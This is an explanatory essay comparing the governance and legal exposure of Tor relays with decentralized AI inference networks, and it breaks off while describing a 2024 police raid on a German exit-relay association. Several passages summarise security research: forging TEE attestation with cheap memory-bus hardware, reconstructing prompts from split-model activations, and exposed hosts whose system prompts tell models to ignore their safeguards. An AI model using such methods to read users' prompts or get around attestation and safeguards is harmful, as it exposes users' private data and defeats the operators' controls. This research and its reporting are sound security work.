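# What Decentralized AI Inference and Compute Networks Can Learn from the Governance of Tor

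## How do Tor and decentralized AI networks work?

Tor is a network of volunteers' computers that hides who is talking to whom on the internet. The US Naval Research Laboratory originally developed it to protect government communications. Its users now include journalists, lawyers, companies and people living under censorship, according to *I Want to Run a Relay*, a guide for universities from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Criminals use it too, so for about two decades the people who keep Tor running have had to deal with police, hosting companies and angry strangers over traffic they passed on but did not send.

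Decentralized AI networks, which are much younger than Tor, use strangers' computers to run AI models for anyone who sends a request. The models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) and run them. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Like Tor's volunteers, people who lend a graphics card to such a network handle requests from people they will never meet, some of whom will want something illegal or dangerous. Whether the similarity goes further depends first on what the machines in each network do.

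### A connection through Tor

When someone opens a web page through Tor, the Tor program on their computer picks three relays, computers that pass on encrypted traffic, from a list it has downloaded. It agrees on a separate encryption key with each relay and wraps the request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals where to send the rest. The Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor* explains that a relay can identify only the machines immediately before and after it on the path.

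The guard relay, which comes first, sees the user's internet address but not the requested site, because two layers of encryption still cover the request. According to the Tor Project's *Types of relays*, a guard must be stable and able to carry at least two megabytes per second in each direction. The middle relay sees the addresses of the guard and the exit, but not those of the user or the site. The exit relay removes the last layer of encryption and contacts the website, so the website's logs show the exit's address instead of the user's. The exit can see which site the traffic is for, and can also read the traffic if the site adds no encryption of its own, though most sites now do.

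Anyone who traces an attack or an illegal download made through Tor is led to the exit relay. The Tor Project warns that exits carry the greatest legal exposure of all relays and that nobody should run one from home. Guard and middle relays usually attract no complaints. Operators, the people or organisations that run relays, choose which risk to take through a setting called the exit policy, which determines whether traffic may leave Tor through their machine and, if so, for which destinations.

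### Sites inside Tor

An ordinary Tor connection hides the visitor but not the website. An onion service, which is a website or other service that people can reach only through Tor, also hides its own location from visitors.

The Tor Project explains onion services with the example of a newspaper that wants anonymous tips. The newspaper's server picks three relays as introduction points and connects to each through a separate Tor path, which hides the server's location from them. The server then signs a short document listing the introduction points and uploads it to a directory spread across Tor's relays. The service's address, a string of 56 characters followed by ".onion", contains the public key that a visitor needs to check the signature, so nobody can pose as the newspaper without the matching private key.

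A source with a tip looks up the signed document. The source's Tor program picks another relay as a meeting place, called the rendezvous point, and leaves a one-time secret there. It then sends the secret and the rendezvous point's location to the newspaper's server through an introduction point. If the server accepts, it builds its own path to the rendezvous point and presents the secret, and the two sides can talk. The connection runs through six relays, three chosen by the source's program and three by the server. Because the traffic never leaves Tor, it doesn't pass through an exit relay, so there is no exit operator to receive complaints when an onion service hosts something criminal.

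### Who runs Tor

A user's Tor program needs a list of relays, and anyone who could give it a false list could steer the user onto machines they control. To prevent this, a few trusted servers called directory authorities vote on which relays belong to the network and sign the resulting list, which Tor's developers call the consensus. nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026) listed ten authorities in October 2026: four in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in the Netherlands, Sweden, Austria and Canada. Nine vote on the public list, and a relay needs votes from five of them to be included. The tenth handles bridges, which are relays that Tor keeps off the public list so that censors cannot easily block them.

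The authorities are the most centralized part of Tor. The Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* says that one bad authority should not be able to do much harm, but a few acting together could. To reduce this risk, the authorities' operators choose their own members, and only a small minority of them may work for the Tor Project or sit on its board. Otherwise the organisation that writes the software might also be able to identify its users.

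The Tor Project is a US nonprofit that maintains the Tor software, though people also use the name for the wider community of volunteers. Most relays belong to others, including individuals and associations such as Nos Oignons in France and DFRI in Sweden, which run exit relays and collect their own donations. The Tor Project's *Donor FAQ* stresses that these groups are separate from the nonprofit, adding, "but we consider that a good thing." So a police officer with a question about an exit relay and a legislator with a complaint about the software need to talk to different people, often in different countries.

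The Tor Project's *Tor Metrics* puts the network's size at thousands of relays and millions of users. The *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, run by the relay operator nothingtohide.nl using the Tor Project's data, gives exact counts. At the start of December 2026, it showed 10,322 relays, of which 485 were offline. There were 2,891 exit relays, and about half of those also qualified as guards. Tor gives each relay a weight that determines how often users' programs choose it. The relays were in 78 countries, but those in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States held about two thirds of the total weight. A single operator can also hold a significant share. In mid-October, prsv.ch ran 348 relays with nearly 7% of the weight, according to nothingtohide.nl's *Families by bandwidth* (2026).

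### A request through an AI network

Decentralized AI networks differ from one another more than Tor's relays do, but most need the same few roles. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes these roles for a design called the Open Inference Market, which has an early live version named BeeNet.

A user sends a request that specifies a model, a deadline and a maximum price. It goes to a gateway, the service that passes users' requests to workers. A worker is a computer that runs models for other people, also called a miner, a provider or a node, depending on the network. Each worker has already sent the gateway a signed offer listing its hardware, the models it can run, the hours it is available and its price, and the gateway has tested it with questions it already has the answers to. The gateway looks for a worker that fits the request, preferably one with the right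 model already loaded. It then signs a record of the job, including a digital fingerprint of the exact model, and sends the job to the worker. The worker runs the model and returns the answer with a signed proof of completion, and both the worker and the gateway sign a receipt.

In this design, the owner of an ordinary worker can read the prompt, so Lin and Zhang let outside machines take only jobs whose senders have explicitly agreed to it.

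Two more roles begin after the worker produces the answer. An auditor (called a validator on many networks) may rerun the job to check that the worker used the model the customer ordered, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and the customer may not notice. The payment layer holds the worker's earnings for a while (seven days in Lin and Zhang's worked example) and releases them if no dispute arises. A volunteer network can operate without payments, though auditing may still be useful.

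These roles are separate in design, but one company can hold all of them except the worker's. Lin and Zhang recommend starting that way, arguing that a useful service first needs someone responsible for delivery. Under their plan, anyone can supply computers from the start, and the company hands over record-keeping, judging and payment later, one at a time.

The prices also favor large gateways. BeeNet charges 8 cents for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and passes 5.6 cents of that to the worker's owner. Lin and Zhang estimate that a home graphics card answering one request at a time uses 7.8 cents of electricity to produce the same million tokens, so its owner loses money. If the card handles many requests together at four times the total speed, the electricity comes to 1.9 cents. To make money, an owner therefore needs a gateway with enough customers to keep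 the card busy with many requests at once.

The model's publisher, the company or group that trained it and released its parameters, is not on this path. A worker runs its own copy of the model and sends nothing back to the publisher. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) give Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as examples of open-weight families. They point out that altered copies of such models, including copies with their safeguards broken, circulate on sharing sites and that no one can recall them.

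Some researchers have borrowed from Tor to avoid relying on a gateway. *GenTorrent* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which users forward one another's requests. Each user's program sets up several paths, each running through three other users' computers, a length taken from Tor. It encrypts the prompt, cuts it into pieces and sends them by different paths. Once enough pieces arrive, the worker can rebuild and read the whole prompt without learning the address of the person who wrote it. A small committee of verification nodes, which might belong to well-known university research groups, keeps signed lists of users and workers, a role similar to that of Tor's directory authorities. Fang and colleagues tested a prototype in a public cloud, with artificial delays to imitate the wider internet, so the design has yet to be tested with real users who don't know one another.

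### Four networks

The word "decentralized" on a project's website is a poor guide to who controls what. Hu and Rong divide AI systems into six layers, including the model, the computers and the ownership, and observe that a system may be open to all at one layer and closed at another. They argue that partial openness at several layers can make a system impossible for any authority to govern. That may be true of their extreme cases, such as software agents that hold their own money and pay for their own computing. But several networks that ordinary users can reach look more governable, because a single party runs an essential part of each one.

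AI Horde is a cluster of volunteers' machines that generate text and images for people without a powerful graphics card. Anyone can add a machine or withdraw it. The more a person contributes, the sooner the cluster serves that person's own requests. Although volunteers run the workers, the queue is centralized. One shared piece of middleware acts as the gateway, registering accounts, issuing the keys that identify users and putting requests in order. In 2024, AI Horde said people could also use the service anonymously by entering a key of ten zeros, but warned that it might remove this mode if the service became overloaded.

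Petals, which began as a research project in 2022, spreads one model over many machines. A large language model is a stack of layers, and each Petals worker holds a run of neighbouring layers, so it can contribute to a model far too big for its own memory. The user's computer turns the prompt into numbers, which pass from worker to worker through the whole stack, once for every token of the answer. Petals has no central gateway. Workers announce which layers they hold in a directory that the participants share, and the user's program uses it to assemble a chain of workers. Newcomers depend on the developers for the software and for the first addresses through which a new machine finds the others.

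AI Horde and Petals both depend on donated time and hardware, and it is uncertain whether either public network was still answering requests in late 2026. Chutes, a paid service, was still active, and on 4 November 2026 it added seven more open-weight models at prices from 30 cents per million input tokens. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network made up of many "subnets", each of which rewards a different kind of work with Bittensor's own currency. Customers can pay Chutes with account credits instead of that currency.

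The owners of Chutes' workers can be anonymous, and nobody has to approve them in person, but nearly everything else goes through a central system. Chutes' security documentation describes a "central validator and API server" that builds and signs all the software the workers run, checks the workers at random times, drops any that fail, and relays customers' requests. One organisation therefore runs the gateway and the validator as a single system. Chutes describes itself as a collective without a chief executive, operating under a company called Chutes Global Corp. That may accurately describe how its staff make decisions, but the network still runs through a central server.

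Chutes also uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that hides a computation from the owner of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the working memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and exchanges data with the graphics card over an encrypted channel. Because an owner could lie about having this hardware, the validator tests for it by sending the worker a random number. The worker's processor returns the number with measurements of the software it loaded at start-up, all signed with a key built into the chip. If the signature is genuine and every measurement matches the approved version, the worker receives the key that unlocks its disk and can begin. Chutes promises that not even the machine's owner can then see a customer's data, a rather strong promise given that it acknowledges in the same document that TEEs have had security holes before and probably will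 again. Even so, the company is moving all its workers to TEEs and dropping models that cannot run on them, according to TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*.

A prompt can also pass through more than one gateway. In October 2026 Chutes became a supplier to SayGM, a gateway on another Bittensor subnet that sells access to many models through one account. A prompt may now go from a user to SayGM, then to Chutes, and then to an anonymous owner's machine, without passing through the model's publisher.

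Akash works at a lower level, as a market for general computing. Anyone can offer or rent graphics cards, and a protocol rather than a company matches the two sides. Hu and Rong still treated it as a working market in May 2026, though its state at the end of the year is less certain than that of Chutes. The renter decides what to install, whether an open-weight model or an ordinary website. The renter's users need not go through a common gateway. Instead, the renter takes over that role, picks the model and sets any rules, while the machine's owner supplies electricity and hardware, much as a small hosting company would. Only the maintenance of the market's software remains concentrated in a small group. Hu and Rong highlight that other projects, such as Phala and Marlin, have already gone further by putting TEEs on open markets of this kind, so that people can rent a stranger's machine without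 the owner being able to look inside.

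## How far does an AI worker resemble a Tor relay?

People who run Tor relays and people who run AI workers both lend their machines to strangers. A relay passes on data that somebody else wrote, usually in a form its operator cannot read, whereas a worker generates new output from a request, and its operator can usually read both the request and the output. The resemblance is close in one case, when a worker's model can use the web, because its traffic then goes out from the operator's own internet address, as it does from an exit relay.

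### One threat, sent through each network

Suppose someone wants to extort money from a company. They could write the threat themselves and use Tor to submit it through the contact form on the company's website, or they could get the text from a model on an AI network and deliver it outside that network. The table shows the path of each request from machine to machine, assuming that the company's website encrypts its connections and that the AI network has an ordinary gateway and no TEEs.

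| Machine | Does its operator see the user's address? | Can its operator read the threat? | Could its operator stop it? | Does the company see its address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor guard relay | Yes | No | Only by dropping connections blindly | No |
| Tor middle relay | No | No | Only by dropping connections blindly | No |
| Tor exit relay | No | No, though it can see which site the traffic is for | Only by blocking the company's site for everyone | Yes |
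| AI gateway | Yes, unless the user hides it | Yes, both prompt and answer | Yes, by refusing the prompt or closing the account | No |
| AI worker | No | Yes, both prompt and answer | Yes, by refusing the job or running a model that declines such requests | No |

In the Tor case, the company's server log contains the exit relay's address and nothing about the sender. EFF's *Why IP Addresses Alone Don't Identify Criminals* (2011) points out that an exit operator is not the source of the traffic and cannot identify who is. People who look up the address contact the operator anyway. The Tor Project's *Understanding potential complaints and best practices for operating an exit relay* gives examples, including a polite email from the FBI about a ransom note and a copyright notice about a Vin Diesel film.

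In the AI case, the company receives text with no internet address attached. Its log contains only the address the sender used to deliver the threat, which might belong to a Tor exit relay. The complaint could then go to the exit's operator instead of the operator of the worker that produced the threat.

Some records connect an answer to the worker that produced it, but the victim of a threat is unlikely to have them. SillyTavern, a chat program that can use AI Horde, records which worker produced each reply, but the person who has that record is the one who requested the threat. In Lin and Zhang's design, the receipt for each job includes a digital fingerprint of the answer. Someone with the exact text could in principle search the receipts for a match, but the search would fail if even one character had been changed.

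The gateway has no real counterpart in Tor, where no single relay can identify both the user and the destination. A gateway may have access to both the user's address and the prompt. AI Horde's privacy policy of March 2024 lists both among the data the service may collect automatically, although AI Horde passes no identifying information to workers. Venice, a commercial gateway, offers a mode that hides the customer's identity from the company running the model. According to Venice's *Privacy*, that company can still read the prompt, and Venice may process the customer's IP address and account details, though it does not store prompts in normal use.

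Removing the gateway doesn't necessarily make an AI network more like Tor. Antseed, a paid network, connects buyers directly to the providers who run or resell models. Antseed's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a provider sees a "peer" and a payment wallet instead of a named account. But on a direct connection, the provider would ordinarily also see the buyer's internet address, unless the buyer hid it with a tool such as Tor. An ordinary Antseed provider can also read the prompt, so it may know more about a user than any Tor relay.

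Operators on both networks have some control over what their machines do. A Tor exit operator chooses which destinations to allow, and an AI Horde operator chooses which models to serve. The choice of model matters more in the extortion case, because some models would not write the threat. But one operator's refusal rarely stops a user on either network, because a Tor user can try a different exit and the extortionist can look for a worker with a model that will write the threat.

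### Passing something on and producing it

The Tor relays delivered a threat the user had already written, while the AI worker generated the threat from the user's request. How much a worker contributes depends on the request. It adds very little when it corrects the spelling in a finished letter, but supplies nearly every word when it writes the letter from a one-line description.

The worker's operator writes none of this and may never look at it. Even so, the operator cannot truthfully answer a complaint the way an exit operator can, by explaining that the machine only passed the traffic on. The law may treat the two differently for the same reason.

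Most Tor relay operators receive nothing for their bandwidth, while operators on many AI networks, including BeeNet, work for money. Antseed's providers set their own prices and receive a digital currency tied to the dollar, less a 4% fee. AI Horde is more like Tor. Its workers earn points called kudos, which give them priority in the queue and which AI Horde's terms forbid anyone to buy or sell.

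An operator paid for every token has a reason to accept every job, and perhaps to read the prompts as well. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that an operator could make extra money by reselling prompts, which is one reason their design keeps sensitive jobs away from outside machines. But a network that pays its operators can also withhold payment, which Tor can't do because it doesn't pay relay operators. BeeNet's delay before it pays operators could deter misconduct other than cheating on the model.

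### What a worker's operator can find out

AI Horde's standard software does not show prompts or replies to the worker's operator. But the software is open source, and SillyTavern's documentation warns that an operator can change it to log everything. Users can limit their requests to "trusted" workers, which have been on the network for a while, but their operators could be reading prompts too.

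Exit relays once had much the same problem. Tails' *Limitations of the Tor network* notes that some people have used exits to collect sensitive information from unencrypted connections. Encryption between the user and the website largely solved this, because an exit can deliver traffic without understanding it. A worker needs the prompt in usable form to compute an answer, so encrypting the connection cannot keep the prompt from it. To protect prompts, AI networks have tried TEEs and splitting the model.

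#### Workers that use a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a machine process a prompt without its operator being able to read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version, built on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics cards, that protects the prompt, the answer, the model's parameters and all intermediate values. If the protection works, the operator of a TEE worker behind a gateway is in about the same position as the operator of a Tor middle relay, and knows neither who the user is nor what they want.

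Memory encryption does not always protect data from someone who can open the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fits between a server's memory and its circuit board and records the data passing through. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. The data it records is encrypted, but the processors tested always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated values produce repeated patterns. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to recover a key that Intel's system uses to certify the software on a machine.

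They could use that key to sign false reports about any machine. They ran AI work without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check. The programs they broke into this way included a language model front end built with tools from the TEE project Phala. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with a software update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that the fix requires hardware changes.

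Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of attack, because they expect TEEs to sit in guarded data centres. Open AI networks, however, use TEEs to keep out the operator, who may have the machine at home and as much time as they like to tamper with it.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a TEE's signed report shows which software is running but not where the machine is. It proposes combining the report with a certificate that a cloud company issues for its own hardware, so that users can check that the machine is in a known data centre. The proposal assumes that the company won't tamper with the machine, because getting caught would cost more in lost business than the attack could earn. Adding the certificate would make the privacy promise much more believable, but it would also exclude home computers and give police and complainants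 an established company to contact, so a network that adopted it would become less like Tor.

Someone may be able to read the prompt even if nobody has tampered with the TEE. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) acknowledges that malicious software inside the TEE could log prompts. Chutes supplies the software that runs there, so customers have to trust Chutes instead of the worker's operator. On Antseed, the standard check covers the provider's own machine, but the provider may forward the prompt to another computer that runs the model. Antseed does not guarantee that the second computer uses a TEE.

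#### Workers that hold part of a model

On a network such as Petals, a worker receives only the numbers that earlier layers of the model produced. A person cannot make sense of these numbers by looking at them, but because the model is open-weight, any operator can download the earlier layers and use them to work backwards to the prompt.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it can be to recover a prompt from the numbers that a model's earlier layers produce. The attack program starts with a random guess at the prompt, runs it through those layers and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the result closer to the numbers the attacker received. After up to 2,000 rounds, it replaces each guessed value with the nearest real token. In tests on ten models, with the attacker receiving the numbers after the first five blocks of layers, the program recovered more than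 98% of the prompt's tokens in most cases. For a 100-token prompt, 1,000 rounds took about 20 seconds on a single high-end gaming graphics card and were enough to recover most of the meaning.

Putting more than five blocks between the prompt and the attacker is not a dependable defence, although in a test on a small model Fan and colleagues' attack became less accurate as they added blocks. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the model Llama-65B among four participants and attacked from the last participant's position, after the prompt had passed through three quarters of the layers. Their more elaborate method recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a collection of Skytrax reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

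Adding random noise to the numbers before sending them on did not help much either. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of the tokens from noisy values. Fan and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruined the model's answer, although they propose more targeted noise that does less damage.

Splitting a model therefore protects prompts only from operators who don't try to read them. A Tor middle relay's operator can't read users' traffic even if they try, because they lack the necessary encryption keys. If a split-model operator claims not to have known what a user asked for, that may well be true, but the system would have allowed them to find out.

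### When a worker acts like an exit relay

A language model produces text, so it cannot open a web page by itself. To give it tools, a developer instructs it to write requests in a fixed format, such as the address of a page to fetch or a command to run. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which can then write another. When the request is for a web page, the website receives the IP address of whichever machine fetched it.

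The machine that runs an AI model's tools is often the user's own computer. The worker sends back the model's request, and the user's program acts on it. A gateway can also run the tools. Venice's web search needs readable text outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so Venice turns it off when a customer encrypts prompts all the way to the TEE. In both arrangements, the worker's address stays out of the website's logs. The worker's operator takes on an exit relay's risk only if the worker itself connects to the website.

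Suppose the extortionist finds a worker that does this and asks its model to break into the company's website by guessing passwords. The company would log hundreds of attempts from the internet connection of the worker's operator. EFF warns that police have mistaken exit operators for the source of other people's traffic, sometimes with serious consequences. Police could easily make the same mistake about a worker's operator.

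The worker's operator might find the mistake harder to correct. Tor publishes its relays' addresses, so when US immigration and customs agents seized an exit operator's computers in 2011, EFF could tell them to check the Tor Project's website. Workers on AI Horde, and home workers in Lin and Zhang's design, accept no incoming connections and only connect outwards to collect jobs. This protects the machines from attack, but it also prevents outsiders from finding them by scanning the internet. Unless the network publishes its workers' addresses, an investigator has no quick way to learn that a suspicious address belongs to a worker. Websites can also use Tor's list to block its exits, and they would need a similar list to block AI workers.

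An AI worker also produces content, whereas an exit relay sends requests that its user made. In the password example, the user gave a general instruction and the model on the operator's machine wrote each attempt.

Operators can avoid this problem by preventing their workers from reaching the web. Chutes has an optional program, which it describes as "typically enabled", that blocks all outgoing traffic from a worker except to Chutes' own validator. If a model writes a request to a stranger's website, the worker will not send it. This resembles the exit policy of a relay that allows no traffic to leave Tor. In both networks, this setting largely determines whether an operator's address turns up in a victim's logs.

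### AI servers outside any network

Some machines run AI models for strangers without a gateway, a validator or any maintainer who could remove them. Many of them use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Ollama normally answers only requests from the same machine. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, often without a password, and some owners may not realise they have done so.

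In a 293-day search, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*, January 2026). About 30% were in China and just over 20% in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. Many were on home or office connections, though large cloud companies hosted about a third.

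Most of the hosts did not stay long. A core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, while 36% of the hosts appeared only once. When SentinelLABS attributes most of the "activity" to this core, it is counting how often the scanners saw a host, not how much work the host did. The total number of hosts may be too high. If the researchers counted internet addresses, as scans of this kind usually do, a home computer whose provider gave it a new address would count twice.

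Just over 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools. SentinelLABS rates this as the most serious danger, because a stranger might be able to make such a host run commands or open private files. On a home connection, the host could also make an attacker's traffic look like that of an ordinary household. It would then resemble an exit relay whose operator never agreed to run one. But the 48% is based on what hosts report about their models' abilities. A model that can write a tool request still needs other software to carry it out, and the scan did not establish how many hosts had that software, so the number that could act as exits might be far smaller.

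The researchers also found at least 201 hosts, roughly one in 870, with standard prompts that instruct the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only the prompts that hosts disclosed, and a model altered to remove its safeguards would not need such a prompt.

SentinelLABS and Censys could not classify 16% or 19% of the hosts by type of network, depending on the method. A host with no label in a database still has an internet address, and some provider supplies its connection, so SentinelLABS goes too far in concluding that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. A victim could complain to the host's provider, although it might not respond.

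SentinelLABS calls this pattern "governance inversion." Rules for online services usually assume that a few companies run the service and can watch for abuse, limit use and close accounts. With exposed Ollama hosts, responsibility is spread over thousands of homes and offices, while nearly everyone depends on models from the same few publishers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families by every measure the researchers used. These publishers are easy to find, but they cannot see or switch off the copies. The people who could switch them off are hard to reach.

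In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes a similar gap in the tools available to regulators. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training and found that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. But these ratings are based on the practices of large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

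Tor also has many scattered operators who depend on a small group for their software, but its directory authorities can remove a bad relay from the list that users' programs rely on. Many AI networks have a similar point of control in their gateways, so the Ollama findings do not describe networks such as Chutes or AI Horde.

The findings also reveal little about how much abuse takes place, because SentinelLABS explains what attackers could do with exposed hosts but does not count attacks. Some criminals do exploit poorly protected models. SecurityWeek cites a report from Pillar Security, another security company, about one who hijacked more than 30 models and made money from them. That case confirms the risk is real but does not show what share of the 175,108 hosts has been misused.

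Nobody built the exposed Ollama hosts as a network, though SentinelLABS's headline calls them an "anonymous AI network". They share no directory, gateway or rules, and their owners did not necessarily agree to serve strangers. AI Horde can stop sending jobs to a worker that misbehaves, but to take an exposed Ollama host offline, someone has to reach its owner or the company that provides its connection.

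## What has happened to people who run Tor exit relays?

Police in several countries have searched exit operators' homes and taken their computers over traffic that other people sent through Tor. Most publicly known investigations ended without charges or with the operator cleared. The clearest exception is William Weber, whom an Austrian court convicted in 2014, partly because of what he had written in online chats.

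### Searches in the United States

In spring 2011, agents from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) searched Nolan King's home and took six hard drives. They had traced a suspicious internet address to an account at his house, where he was running an exit relay. After EFF explained the relay to ICE, the agency returned the drives but warned King that "this could happen again." EFF then sent a letter, and ICE confirmed that it had kept no data and was no longer interested in him.

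The agents could have discovered the relay before the search by using ExoneraTor, a free online tool that shows whether a Tor exit was probably running at a given IP address on a given date. EFF argued that such checks would keep police from searching innocent people's homes. That argument assumes police will leave an operator alone once they know an IP address belongs to a Tor exit, which later cases make doubtful.

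In April 2015, FBI agents with automatic weapons arrived at 5 a.m. at the Indianapolis family home of a man who ran a Tor relay, according to the news site IBTimes UK. They were investigating a computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets. The relay itself was in a German data centre, and he paid for it through a company in St Louis. The agents took a desktop computer and a household server, and nothing further came of the raid.

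On 30 March 2016, six Seattle detectives woke Jan Bultmann and David Robinson, who ran an exit relay and had co-founded a local privacy group, at 6.15 a.m. with a warrant to search for child pornography. The couple had to sit outside while the detectives examined their equipment. The detectives found no illegal images, took nothing and arrested nobody. IBTimes UK quotes the couple as saying that the detectives' remarks about their cars, jobs and past showed that police had researched them thoroughly. If so, the detectives either missed the relay, which anyone could have looked up, or knew about it and searched anyway.

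US police may have little reason to check whether an address belongs to a Tor exit. A contributor to *Additional legal considerations / protective measures for exit operators*, a discussion on the Tor Project's forum, suggests that officers who learn that it does might lose their legal grounds for a search. If they don't check, they can search in good faith and use anything else illegal they find as evidence. The contributor is not a lawyer and is guessing at motives, but the argument would explain why the free tool for checking goes unused.

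### William Weber's conviction

Weber, an IT administrator in Graz, ran several exit relays on rented servers abroad. In 2012 somebody used one in Poland to upload child abuse images to an Austrian image-hosting site, which reported the upload to the police. In an interview for LowEndBox's *Man Found Guilty of Child Porn, Because He Ran a Tor Exit*, Weber said that the company that rented him the server gave police the internet address he used to log in to his customer account, and that his home internet provider matched that address to his flat.

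The search took place on 28 November 2012, according to *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court* (Anton, 2014), a message that another relay operator in Graz sent to a Tor mailing list. Nine officers carried it out, according to a press report shared on the same list in *Austrian man is latest to be held responsible for traffic* (Marquardt, 2012). They took about 20 computers, along with phones, tablets and game consoles.

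Weber has given two versions of what the police knew about Tor. Soon after the raid, he said that the officers who questioned him seemed familiar with it and became friendlier once he explained that the address belonged to an exit. Years later he told LowEndBox that the investigators, who specialised in child abuse rather than computer crime, had no idea what Tor was. Polish police, at least, had known about the exit for six months before the raid. They had contacted Weber in May about hacking attempts from the same address, and he had told them it was a Tor exit and then shut it down.

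The regional criminal court in Graz convicted Weber on 30 June or 1 July 2014 (reports differ) of helping to distribute child pornography. *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator* (Husovec, 2014), a legal commentary, gives the sentence as three months in prison, suspended for three years, though Weber later remembered five years of probation. The news site The Local reported that he also had to pay €30,000 in court costs and legal fees.

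Under section 12 of the Austrian criminal code, a person who contributes to someone else's crime is also guilty of it. The prosecution had to show at least indirect intent, roughly meaning that Weber seriously expected such a crime and accepted it. Husovec argues that running an exit would not be enough to prove this. The court also had chat logs in which Weber told an unidentified person, "You can host child porn on our servers," and recommended Tor for the purpose. Weber confirmed that the logs were real but said the court took them out of context. He told LowEndBox that he had been explaining what customers could and couldn't host with a company he owned. According to the press summary that Anton passed on, the court also considered an interview in which Weber was asked whether he knew that people could use Tor to distribute child pornography and replied, in cruder words, that he didn't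 care.

The Local gave a more alarming account of the ruling, in which Weber was guilty simply because he knew that criminals could use his exit. That would make nearly every exit operator in Austria guilty, since anyone who runs an exit knows that some criminals use Tor. But the same article quotes Maximilian Schubert of the Austrian internet providers' association, who said the decision depended heavily on Weber's own statements, which the court saw as encouragement. In *Legal Attacks Against Tor*, the security writer Schneier (2014) linked to an early article about the case, then added a note the next day that the article seemed to be wrong. Schubert's explanation fits the evidence better, but it is hard to be certain because the first commentators relied on press coverage, and the court had still not issued a written ruling two days after the verdict.

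No higher court examined the question. Weber told reporters that he couldn't afford to appeal, and The Local reported that the court reduced his sentence because he waived his right to appeal. On 3 July 2014, Weber's lawyer met Austrian relay operators and told them he thought the judgment was wrong. One attendee summarized the meeting in the thread that Anton replied to, writing that running a relay or an exit was still legal in Austria. By December 2015, Johannes Kepler University in Linz had its own exit, which Hörmanseder (2015) presented at an event on online privacy in *Implementierung des Tor-Exit-Nodes an der JKU*.

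### Has anyone been prosecuted for running a relay?

EFF writes in its *Legal FAQ*, last reviewed in March 2023, that it knows of nobody "sued, prosecuted, or convicted for running a Tor relay." The same paragraph mentions Dmitry Bogatov, a Russian mathematics instructor and relay operator. Russian authorities arrested him in 2017 and later cleared him of the charges.

The statement is accurate if "for running a Tor relay" means that running the relay was itself the offence. EFF gives Bogatov as an example of police mistaking an operator for the source of somebody else's traffic. Police suspected him because of his relay, but running it was not the crime he was accused of. Weber's case, which the FAQ does not mention, is harder to reconcile with the statement. The court convicted him because his relay carried the images, which made it part of his contribution to the crime, and because his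 statements persuaded the court that he had the necessary intent.

EFF was also writing mainly about US law, as it says at the top of the page. A cautious reading is that EFF knows of no court that has punished someone merely for running a relay. Operators have still faced criminal charges over traffic that passed through their relays.

Some people would add Conrad Rockenhaus, a former US exit operator, to the list. In *(JAILED) U.S. Tor Operator Persecuted by FBI After Refusing Decrypt Requests*, his wife wrote to Tor's relay operators that he had refused to help the FBI decrypt traffic from his exits and that the government arrested him months later on a pretext (Rockenhaus, 2025). The charge concerned his former employer's computer network, which he took down after the company dismissed his team. A court convicted him on one count. When she wrote, he was in jail again, in Michigan.

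Another member of the mailing list linked to three court dockets and summarised their allegations. According to this summary, Rockenhaus was in jail for breaking the terms of his supervised release. He had allegedly missed payments to the victim, lost touch with his probation officer, used an unauthorised phone and tried to get around monitoring software. His wife agreed that the summary gave the government's position accurately, but said that every allegation was false and that an officer had lied under oath about ordinary graphics software.

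Both sides agree that the conviction was for something unrelated to Tor, but they dispute whether the FBI's interest in his exits prompted the case. In the thread, the evidence for a connection is his wife's account of the FBI's request and the timing, since she says the deadline for bringing the old charge was only a couple of months away. The request as she describes it would have achieved little, because an exit operator cannot decrypt traffic that a website encrypts. The FBI might have wanted him to record unencrypted traffic, but she does not say so. Until stronger evidence appears, the case should not count as a prosecution for running a relay.

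### The raid on Artikel 5 e.V.

Artikel 5 e.V., a German nonprofit association, runs exit relays. Police searched its registered address, the home and office of board member Gero Kühn, in 2017 and again on 16 August 2024. In *Another police raid in Germany*, Kühn (2024) wrote that armed officers spent an hour and a half in his living room. To make him cooperate, they threatened to take away a truckload of hardware, which would have ruined his software business.

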